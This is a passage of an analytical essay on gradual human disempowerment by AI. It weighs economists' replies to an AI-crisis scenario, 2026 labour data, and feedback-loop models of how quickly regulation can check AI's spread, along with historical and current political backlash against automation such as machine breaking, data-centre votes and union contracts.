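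They also disagreed about who controls a state. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, with officials approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems served a particular president instead, the country would be moving towards dictatorship. He compared future officials to the British monarch, in whose name the government does many things. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power without noticing. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs had good reason to give up their powers peacefully.

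Kulveit's reply seriously weakens the idea that shares and taxes would keep ordinary people secure. It is less successful at showing how the people who own or command obedient AI systems would lose control of them, and it doesn't address the argument that a slow process leaves time to respond.

### The dispute over the Citrini scenario

A more public version of this disagreement followed CitriniResearch's memo about an economic crisis caused by AI. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman wrote that the memo might have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones share index the following Monday. He and several other economists replied that more forces would restrain such a crisis than the memo accounts for.

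One counter-force is slow adoption. Citadel Securities (2026) argued that new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. It wrote that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption," because AI that helps to improve AI still has to get through budgets, regulations and office politics. The firm cited survey data showing that the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI daily at work was roughly stable. This is limited evidence about replacement, because an AI system that takes over a whole job doesn't add to the number of workers using AI. Adoption can also level off at a very high level, as it did with electricity.

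The economists objected most strongly to "Ghost GDP", the memo's name for output that appears in national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. In the memo, labour's share of American GDP falls from 56% to 46%. Albrecht accepts that this would be a massive shift, but says the money would go to owners of capital, who would spend some and invest the rest. The memo itself describes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

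That rules out Ghost GDP, but not a recession. Suppose workers spend 95 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 50 cents. If $10 of every $100 in income moves from workers to owners, consumer spending falls by $4.50. Output stays the same if companies, governments or foreign customers spend an extra $4.50. Otherwise, it falls until income and spending match again, so the accounts balance in either case.

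In *On that AI "doom loop"*, a note for the research firm Capital Economics, Neil Shearing (2026) mainly argues that when AI makes travel agents or insurers unnecessary, their lost revenue is a saving for their customers, who can spend it elsewhere. He recognises the risk that if most of the gains went to a few technology companies and they saved the money, demand could fall and unemployment could rise. He responds that governments could tax the excess profits and spend them, and cites the pandemic as proof that they can act on a large scale.

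CitriniResearch had anticipated that comparison. Its memo notes that governments accepted huge pandemic deficits because they expected them to be temporary, whereas workers replaced by AI might need support indefinitely. The federal government also gets much of its money from taxes on work, so its revenue would fall as more people needed help. In the scenario, receipts are running 12% below official projections by early 2028. A tax on profits or computing could fill the gap, but Congress would have to pass it.

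Krugman accepts that a recession could happen in one case, if the losers were so deeply in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence for this. The memo's financial loop involves indebted companies and households, yet Krugman leaves it largely unexamined. Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, does consider a financial crisis caused by failing businesses, but judges it unlikely.

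Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. It expects the cost of computing to keep some workers from being replaced, and Albrecht expects falling wages to do the same.

### Who was arguing, and what happened next

The firms in this dispute all had a commercial interest in it, which is a reason to check the figures. CitriniResearch is an investment research firm, and its memo refers to "our portfolios". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the firm became the top finance publication on Substack after spotting early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. Citadel Securities is a market maker, which earns money by buying and selling securities with its clients. It wrote its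 reply for institutional clients, and a disclaimer states that the document isn't investment research. Capital Economics sells research to subscribers, and Shearing wrote after many of them asked about the memo.

Citadel Securities put American unemployment at 4.28% in February 2026. By November it was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work. Rainey reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year and that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November (*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

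AI is not the only possible reason. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker pointed to near-zero net immigration, which means the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. That number would probably be rising if AI were driving many people to give up looking for work.

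Low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute CitriniResearch's memo, because its scenario has unemployment surging only in 2027. Job openings are a better test, since the memo has them collapsing by October 2026. *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (ABC News, 2026) gives the actual total, and *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports which industries led.

| Measure, late 2026 | Scenario | Actual |
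|---|---|---|
| Job openings in October | below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | about 1.7 | about 0.9 |
| White-collar openings | collapsing | finance and professional services in the lead |
| Wages after inflation | falling | down about 0.7% in a year |

So far the economy has not followed the scenario. Only the fall in real wages matches it, but that happened because 3.7% inflation outpaced 3% wage growth, whereas the memo predicts a deflationary spiral.

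The evidence on software jobs is mixed. In February, Citadel Securities noted that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% in a year. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the rise in software listings at 15% in October, but reported a 20% fall in employment among young developers. Senior and AI-related roles were driving the recovery. In November, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026), using data that included openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, found that demand for engineers had stalled. It also found that product managers were doing well, although the memo's example of a displaced worker is a product manager who ends up driving for Uber. Citadel Securities was right that listings were rising, but listings can rise while beginners lose work.

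### Growth without influence

Even if the economists are right that AI won't cause a collapse, people could still lose their influence. Smith separates whose jobs AI will take from whether the economy will crash. Political power is a third question, which most of the replies to CitriniResearch don't address.

Pascual Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which AI can do all valuable work with enough computing power. Output keeps growing, but labour's share of it approaches zero, even if wages don't disappear. For example, if total pay stayed at $15 trillion while output grew from $30 trillion to $1,500 trillion, labour's share would fall from 50% to 1%. In Restrepo's model, people and computers eventually make separate contributions that add up to total output, so with labour's share at 1%, a strike by every worker would reduce output by only about 1%.

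The "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated, is a partial precedent. Lichtenberg reports that the economist Robert Allen, who coined the term, thinks Britain and America have been in another since the early 1970s. But employers in both periods still needed workers, so those who missed out on the gains could strike.

The economists' case against a collapse also relies partly on people keeping their influence. Shearing and Citadel Securities expect governments to redistribute income if AI causes enough damage. Voters who had lost their leverage might not be able to insist on this, and a government could instead prevent a slump just by spending more on data centres and weapons. Steady growth might make a correction less likely, because a crash would alarm people while they still had the power to respond.

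## The view that the outcome depends on relative speeds

A third view, alongside the pessimistic and optimistic ones, is that a map with both reinforcing and balancing loops has no fixed outcome, and that the result depends on how quickly delegation to AI grows compared with the response to it. For example, a government that taxes AI profits two years after mass layoffs begin might protect the people who lost their jobs, while one that takes ten years might no longer have the power to collect the tax. Pessimists and optimists disagree largely about which case is more likely.

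### A model with the backlash included

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* puts both kinds of loop on one map. Will Petillo and three co-authors published it on 18 June 2026, after building a simulation at AI Safety Camp. According to *AI Safety Camp 11*, a list of the programme's projects, Petillo had proposed mapping routes to an international treaty to pause AI development. The simulation is meant for activists and policymakers, who can change its settings to match their own beliefs.

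The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical progress and market forces that drive AI. These feed into "Perception", which covers present harms and the risk of future ones. Perception feeds into "Response", where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then limits AI development, forming a feedback loop.

Within these layers, AI progress drives two reinforcing loops. In the first, it speeds up further progress by providing better tools and attracting investment. In the second, it makes the economy more dependent on AI and funds lobbying against a pause. A balancing loop leads from harms to regulation, which activists speed up and vested interests obstruct. Safety research forms another balancing loop, since better AI helps researchers control AI, though the systems they have to control also become more powerful.

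The path from harm to regulation has many steps, and each takes time and loses some of the concern. For example, defeatism may keep experts from raising the alarm, and employees who know about a danger may have little protection if they speak out. Companies' voluntary commitments can also make binding rules seem unnecessary. Suppose there are five steps, each of which takes six months and passes on 70% of the concern. About 17% would remain after the last step, two and a half years after the harm.

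Concern can also fade while people wait. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model how public trust in government AI and controversies about it affect each other. In a simplified version without trust, if people retain 70% of last month's controversy and that controversy provokes another 20%, then 90% carries over each month and 8% is left after two years. If it provoked 40% instead, 110% would carry over and the controversy would keep growing. In the full model, too, whether a shock fades depends on how people react and how long they remember, rather than on how much they trusted the system beforehand. Lai and colleagues treat fading as recovery, but anyone trying to pass a law has to do so before concern fades.

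Petillo and his co-authors conclude that anything that removes a delay or loss from this path could be critical. A transparency law might look weak but matter a great deal if it helped a government respond faster to the next incident. They attach even more importance to responses larger than the signal that caused them. The public might overreact to an incident, or correctly see it as a warning of something worse, and politicians might do more than voters demand. In the five-step example, if one step doubled the concern instead of losing 30% of it, the final figure would rise from 17% to 48%.

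This conclusion follows from how the authors built the model. They haven't yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would test whether the results change when the settings vary across reasonable ranges, because they lacked the time and suitable tools. They also corrected the model using their own sense of what was plausible, so a plausible output can't count as independent support for it. They treat the output mainly as a check on their reasoning and consider the diagram more useful.

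The simulation also replaces separate incidents with a steady "incident rate". That could understate large reactions, since a single disaster may lead to legal changes that a hundred small failures wouldn't.

### Reach and limits

A much smaller model in the same post isolates the question of speed. It has a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that responds to the gap between them. The post describes its behaviour in words and graphs. The following equations are a reconstruction that reproduces that behaviour, with K for AI's reach and M for the limits on it:

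dK/dt = a(K − M)

dM/dt = b(K − M)

The left-hand sides are the yearly rates at which K and M change. K − M is the part of AI's reach that nothing yet restrains. It drives further growth at rate a, and people and markets turn it into new limits at rate b, the conversion rate. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(K − M)/dt = (a − b)(K − M)

so the gap grows if a is larger than b and shrinks if b is larger than a. If M starts at zero and b is larger, K levels off at its starting value times b/(b − a).

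Suppose K starts at 1, M starts at 0, and a is 0.5 a year.

| Conversion rate b | K after 3 years | K after 10 years | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 | settles at 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | grows in a straight line |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 9.6 | grows faster and faster |

Every row has a balancing loop, so finding one that a map left out isn't enough to show that delegation will stop, because the loop also has to be fast enough. This is a problem both for critics who treat each missing counter-force as a refutation and for pessimists who treat slow growth in the limits as a sign that the limits will fail.

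Someone with imprecise measurements of AI's reach also couldn't tell early on which outcome was coming. After three years, the values in the bottom three rows differ by less than 20%, although K eventually levels off in one row and grows without limit in the other two.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difficulty in a model where AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes infinite and the model breaks down. An observer sees every improvement and has to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% error rate. If each improvement adds 1% to AI's capability, this takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the breakdown. If each improvement doubles capability, it takes 17 months and leaves less than two months. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and a real observer would know much less.

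One limit of the reconstruction is that K stops growing only when M has completely caught up with it, whereas real growth might level off while plenty of unrestrained AI is still in use. Another is that both rates are constant, although laws, prices and public anger don't all respond at the same pace.

### When limits start late

If b is 1.0 but no limits develop for the first three years, K grows to 4.5 in that time and eventually settles near 9 instead of at 2. The conversion rate is still fast enough to stop the growth, so the delay only raises the level at which it stops. Each extra year of delay multiplies that final level by about 1.65.

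That difference could determine the outcome if passing some level of K can't be undone. Suppose that when K reaches 5, ministries dismiss the last officials who can do their work without AI. K never reaches 5 if limits begin at once, but if they begin after three years, K passes 5 about three months later, and the officials are gone by the time growth levels off. To keep K below 5, the limits would have to begin within about 22 months.

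In her ranking of places to intervene in a system, the system dynamics researcher Donella Meadows writes that a long delay combined with a threshold for irreversible damage leads to overshoot and collapse. She stresses that a delay is long or short only relative to how fast the thing being controlled is changing. A three-year delay in AI law might be harmless if AI's reach doubled every thirty years.

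Studying only the first three years would also be misleading about which loop dominates. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, call a loop or set of loops dominant if it accounts for at least half of the observed change in a model over a chosen period. In the example with the late start, the reinforcing loop accounts for all the change during the first three years because the limits haven't begun, so data from those years alone would suggest that nothing limits it. A claim that one loop dominates should therefore state the period it covers.

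### When every response lags

Many institutions are slow every time they respond, which is a different kind of delay from a single late start. For example, a regulator might always work from year-old figures, so it sets new limits based on the gap as it was a year earlier. This recurring delay can determine whether growth settles at all.

Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives a formula for the longest lag that a system of this type can tolerate. For the reconstruction, with b larger than a, it becomes

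longest lag = arccos(a/b) / √(b² − a²)

with the angle in radians. If a is 0.5 and b is 1.0, the answer is 1.2 years. With a one-year lag, K overshoots to about 2.6, then swings back and settles at 2. With a three-year lag, K climbs to more than 17 in just under eight years before it first falls, and each later swing is larger than the last. The later swings eventually take K below zero, which is meaningless, so the first peak is the part worth noticing.

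The formula also implies that making responses larger is safer if they are quick too. Raising b from 1.0 to 2.0 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 1.2 years to 0.7. With a one-year lag, the larger response would lower the first peak from 2.6 to 2.0, which could be enough to avoid an irreversible loss, but the swings would then grow instead of dying out. In politics, that might look like a sweeping ban after a scandal, followed by a repeal when the ban proved unworkable and a rush back to AI.

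K can't settle if the lag exceeds 1/a, however large the conversion rate b is. In this example, that limit is two years, and doubling a would reduce it to one.

The same relationship applies to balancing a stick on the palm of a hand. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it tips over faster, while the person's reactions take just as long. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that however skilled the person is, the worst-case amplification of errors in what they see is at least e^(pτ), where p is the rate at which the stick tips and τ is the reaction delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this minimum is about 2.6 for a light stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for one a quarter as long.

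### Slowing the growth

If delays are hard to shorten, people could try to slow AI down instead. Meadows says slowing growth is usually more powerful than strengthening balancing loops, and compares it to slowing a car rather than asking for better brakes.

The example with a three-year late start supports this, with a qualification. If b is 1.0, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.25 from the beginning lowers the final level of K from 9 to 2.8. Doubling b to 2.0 instead lowers it only to 6, because K has already reached 4.5 before any limits begin. But if the cut in a also starts three years late, K again settles at 6. The advantage of slowing growth therefore comes entirely from doing it before the other limits take effect, which requires somebody to agree to it early.

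Proposals of this kind are now fairly common among people who work on AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. The plan would slow research, make AI companies disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a request from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees want governments to prepare the means of slowing down, but aren't asking for a slower pace now.

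Slow adoption may provide some of this slowdown without a treaty. In one version of Li and colleagues' model, every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can help with further research. Any such delay, however short, prevents progress from becoming infinite, which gives some support to the argument that budgets and office politics hold AI back. But progress still accelerates. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of AI's capability doubles about every 6.4 months, so adoption delays could slow the reinforcing loop without stopping it.

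In another version, AI systems research both AI capability and the oversight of AI, with a fixed share of their effort going to each. The paper compares how well each kind of research responds to extra effort, after allowing for how fast new ideas get harder to find. If oversight does worse on this measure, it eventually becomes negligible relative to capability, whatever the fixed share. But a larger share for oversight delays the breakdown. By the paper's formula, moving half of the effort away from capability would push it back from about 17 months to 44. The extra 27 months might be very valuable to a parliament.

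A share that rises as AI improves can do more to limit growth than a fixed share, because it forms a balancing loop. If 47% of the effort went to other work when AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable, runaway growth would become ordinary exponential growth. However, Li and colleagues also give an example in which a rising share prevents runaway growth but oversight still falls behind.

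### What would settle the disagreement

One key question is how fast each counter-force responds, including the time people need to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out. A company that still has the staff can take its customer calls back from an AI system within weeks, but a new law might take years of hearings and court cases to change what companies do. People may disagree about the outcome because they are thinking of different forces.

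A counter-force has to be strong enough as well as fast enough. A fine can arrive the day after an AI system causes harm and still be smaller than the cost of employing a person instead. Meadows compares a weak balancing loop to a thermostat in a house with all the windows open, where the heating comes on when it should but can't keep up. She also warns against removing emergency responses on the grounds that they are expensive and rarely used. With AI, these might include staff who can run a hospital's records by hand, and nobody would notice their absence until they were needed.

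The outcome also depends on whether a counter-force removes existing uses of AI or slows new ones. In the reconstruction, when a is 0.5, a conversion rate of 0.4 is too slow to stop K from growing without end. Halving K at the start, as a large recall of AI products might, would halve it in every later year but would not stop this growth. Lowering a to 0.3 would make K settle at 4, even at the same conversion rate. So a shortage of computing power that slows every new use of AI could do more than a scandal that ends many existing ones.

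The hardest disagreement is whether the force weakens as delegation grows. The reconstruction keeps b constant. Pessimists in effect expect b to fall as K rises, because people with less leverage turn fewer of their grievances into limits. In that case, b could drop below a before the gap closes. Optimists expect growing harm to raise b. We can't tell which of them is right from a conversion rate measured while most people still have jobs and bargaining power.

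## Does political backlash against automation slow it?

Backlash slows automation only if people blame machines for their losses and have enough power to act against the machines. English machine breakers in the early 19th century blamed machines but had little power. Voters today have much more power, but they have often used it against things other than automation.

### Machine breaking in England

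The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed stocking frames, shearing frames and power looms between 1811 and 1813. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. According to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), the Luddites achieved nothing beyond provoking this response. Earlier rulers had often banned labour-saving machines for fear of unrest, but British governments had come to see machinery as vital to the country's trade.

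The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers and local craftsmen attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff, because threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. The unrest spread to 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government later commuted.

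A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest. To isolate the effect of threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes. They identified the machines from farm surveys and nearly 119,000 issues of regional newspapers, where farm advertisements sometimes mentioned a thresher. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in those without one.

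Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore also used differences in soil. Early threshers were worth using only on wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before. This method implies that each extra recorded machine caused about 6.5 more riots. The effect per actual machine is probably smaller, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

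The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. Caprettini and Voth treat this as suggestive, and they think labourers who could find other work left instead of rioting. If so, AI might provoke more anger than earlier machines did, because it could also take the jobs that people would otherwise move to.

It is less clear whether the riots delayed the machines. According to the abstract of a 2017 version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots occurred. The 2020 article doesn't repeat this claim, so the claim is only weak evidence of a delay, and hand threshing eventually disappeared anyway. The riots may have had more effect on politics. Caprettini and Voth say they helped start a period of institutional reform, which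 included the Great Reform Act of 1832, but most farm labourers didn't get the vote until 1884.

### Votes against something else

Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote. Recent elections offer a partial test, since the workers who lose out to industrial robots can vote.

Frey and colleagues compared the growth in robots in the United States between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican vote between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. Each extra robot per thousand workers raised Donald Trump's share of the vote by about 1.3 percentage points. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. The evidence that robots decided the election is much weaker than the evidence that they moved votes. In that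 calculation, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, and she loses the election without it. The effect of each extra robot per thousand workers is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1 points.

Trump "barely mentioned technology", as Frey and colleagues point out, but he promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs lost to automation. Many voters would have accepted a promise to limit automation itself. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could automate, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

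Europe shows a similar pattern. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the jobs that person would probably have held before the robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country adopted robots. According to a summary by Bocconi University, where all three worked, support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people with fairly high exposure than among those with fairly low exposure, a large difference given that average support for these parties was about 5%.

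*We Were the Robots*, an earlier paper by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), found that left-wing parties that offered redistribution gained nothing. It suggests several reasons, including weaker unions and the appeal of "taking back control" from impersonal global forces. It also describes an experiment in which people chose to lay off more immigrants when a company was automating than when it was restructuring for other reasons. Some nationalist parties propose taxing companies that use robots, so some of this anger is directed at automation. But people who were more exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics, which could make an effective backlash less likely.

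*Misattributed blame* argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little for them. Such policies could even speed up automation. For example, if a country admits fewer immigrant farm workers and wages rise, farmers have more reason to buy machines.

Telling people that automation threatens jobs may not be enough to redirect their anger away from immigration and trade. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which Americans learned how many jobs automation threatened. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that this didn't change their views on immigration or trade, or make them more likely to support retraining. Zhang describes similar results in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

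Other experiments have found larger effects. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found little general support for slowing technology at work, but people who were worried about the technology did want it slowed. Worry was not clearly linked to wanting more compensation. A backlash against machines is therefore possible, but it may depend on many more people becoming worried.

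### What people want done about AI

Governments can respond to AI by speeding it up, restricting it or compensating the people it harms, a distinction that *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) applies to debates in 33 parliaments. Only restriction directly counters delegation. Compensation might even speed up delegation by giving people less reason to object.

American polls show strong support for regulating AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February and found that most preferred rules for AI even if the country might lose its lead. In a poll that Harbath describes in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. But 53% also used AI at least once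 a week, so many people who want regulation still use it.

Much of what people want is help for workers rather than restrictions on AI. Vandenbroeck reports that in a survey of two countries, supporters of every party ranked retraining first and regulation of AI second. A poll by Working Families Power, a progressive American group, found broad agreement that the government should act on AI job losses. The group told The New Republic that this action included retraining and benefits for workers replaced by AI, and complained that neither party was taking up the issue.

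One reason politicians hesitate may be that talking about AI does little to mobilize voters. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, and others read nothing. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

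| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Was willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want political action but no more willing to take part in it. Even among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions, one of which favoured AI. Only about 3% of the whole sample signed one. Two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

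People might respond more strongly to a threat to their own work than to a statement about the economy, which may be too abstract. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which workers watched a video of an AI system doing the most common task in their own job. This affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. A longer-term threat may have less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Zhang and Menon in which Americans read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. They became slightly more worried about unemployment, but their policy preferences barely changed.

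People may object to automation for reasons besides wages. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, people who valued work for its own sake and expected AI to harm jobs in their industry judged AI's political impact more negatively. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that compensating people for lost jobs wouldn't satisfy everyone.

Using AI could also weaken the backlash. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which British adults tried generative AI. Afterwards, they felt no more at risk and liked the technology more. If people who like AI then use it more, the result is a reinforcing loop. However, participants also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so liking AI doesn't rule out wanting protection from its effects.

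Elections before 2026 show little sign of a revolt against AI. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did better in 2024 where AI hiring had made workers scarcer. A rise of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involved AI added 3.4 percentage points to their vote. That effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, and other differences between counties may explain part of it, despite the paper's checks. The researchers argue that voters rewarded the party in power for a growing local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. In Western Europe too, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* links AI, unlike earlier automation, to support for the mainstream right. These results come from a period when AI was creating jobs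 in some places and had not yet caused mass layoffs, so they don't show how voters would react if it did.

### The revolt against data centres

In 2026, many Americans turned against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that only 11% of Americans would support building one for AI in their own community. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, which applies to new "hyperscale" centres, the largest kind.

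Opposition to data centres came from both parties, as Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* reported in August. In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a primary for the House of Representatives after calling for a federal ban. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had called his state "the epicenter of AI development" but began pushing to restrict data centres in rural areas. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had courted the industry for years, then imposed new rules after his Republican opponent attacked him for it. These politicians changed course within months, which is very fast for politics.

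Local votes followed on 3 November. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, reported that 33 measures to restrict data centres had passed or were leading late that evening, while about a dozen places had not yet announced totals. Supporters of construction had won only one vote, in North Dakota. According to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, voters backed restrictions in 10 states. Some measures banned data centres, while others paused construction, limited energy use, required a local vote before building or only advised officials. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters objected to AI itself.

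The complaints Whalen lists are about energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland. They form a balancing loop with delegation: more use of AI requires more data centres (+), which cause more local harm (+), which leads to more restrictions (+), which leave less computing power for AI (−). But the goal of this loop is a tolerable level of local harm, so a town that is content with its electricity bills and landscape has no reason to keep objecting, however many jobs AI takes.

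AI companies are already trying to end complaints about electricity bills. Seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a Trump-promoted pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades their projects need. If the pledge worked, it would weaken the backlash without reducing the use of AI, though it would make computing more expensive.

Another weakness is that developers can move a project. techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026) cites an estimate by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, that opponents have blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion. That total combines cancelled projects with late ones, and developers might build the blocked ones elsewhere. It also doesn't show how much computing power was lost relative to how much companies built. Suppose local opposition blocked 20% of the country's planned computing capacity and developers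 rebuilt three-quarters of that elsewhere. Capacity would end up 5% below plan, and if it was growing by 30% a year, it would reach the planned level only about ten weeks late. A national moratorium, which some members of Congress support, would be harder to avoid.

Even so, data centres could be a useful target. Nearly every use of AI depends on them, so a real shortage could slow delegation to AI even in offices where no one protested. The backlash also began while most voters still had jobs, before the loss of leverage that pessimists expect.

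Some of the hostility is directed at uses of AI. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes growing anger in both parties at Flock, which sells AI-powered cameras that read licence plates. Removing the cameras ends one use of AI in a town, while a town that blocks a data centre may keep using AI that runs elsewhere. Weigel describes the campaign against Flock as smaller than the one against data centres. Much of it concerns surveillance, which people might oppose even if police officers read the plates themselves.

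### Union contracts

Unions have limited automation more directly. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days. The contract that followed barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI, though writers could use it with the studio's consent. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Its members later approved a six-year contract that banned fully automated equipment and protected jobs where ports introduced other new technology.

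Both unions had leverage because studios needed scripts and ports couldn't move containers without dockworkers. Unlike the dockers in the earlier example, these unions acted while their members still did most of the work. A strike can also produce new rules much faster than most legislation. But contracts expire, and the outcome of the next negotiation will depend on how much employers need the workers by then. Contracts also don't bind companies outside the agreement, such as a new studio that makes films mostly with AI.

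Automation may shrink the part of the economy that unions cover. A study by Anelli and co-authors followed union membership in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that it fell in regions with more robots. This was mainly because employment moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weaker ones. Within the industries most exposed to robots, membership didn't clearly fall. So a union could keep its strength in a port or a car factory while fewer people worked in such places. The workers in the 2023 column who planned to join a union would counteract this only if they joined and their employers still needed them.

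### Testing whether backlash reaches delegation

So far, backlash has mostly been directed at stand-ins for automation, such as immigration, trade and local buildings. Union contracts are the clearest exception, but they cover few workers. Political backlash may delay some delegation to AI, which could be valuable if people used the time to set more lasting limits. There is not yet good evidence that it would stop the process the maps describe.

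Researchers could use the pledge on electricity costs to test what drives the opposition, by comparing towns where a developer pays for its own power with similar towns where residents share the cost. If opposition disappeared where the developer paid, it was probably about bills. If it remained strong there, and people also voted to limit AI in schools, offices or the police, that would suggest a wider objection to AI.

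To measure the effect on computing power, researchers would have to track whether developers cancelled each blocked project, postponed it or built it elsewhere. They could test whether union contracts slow delegation by comparing dockworkers and screenwriters with people who do similar work without such protection, and checking whether any difference lasts after the contracts expire.

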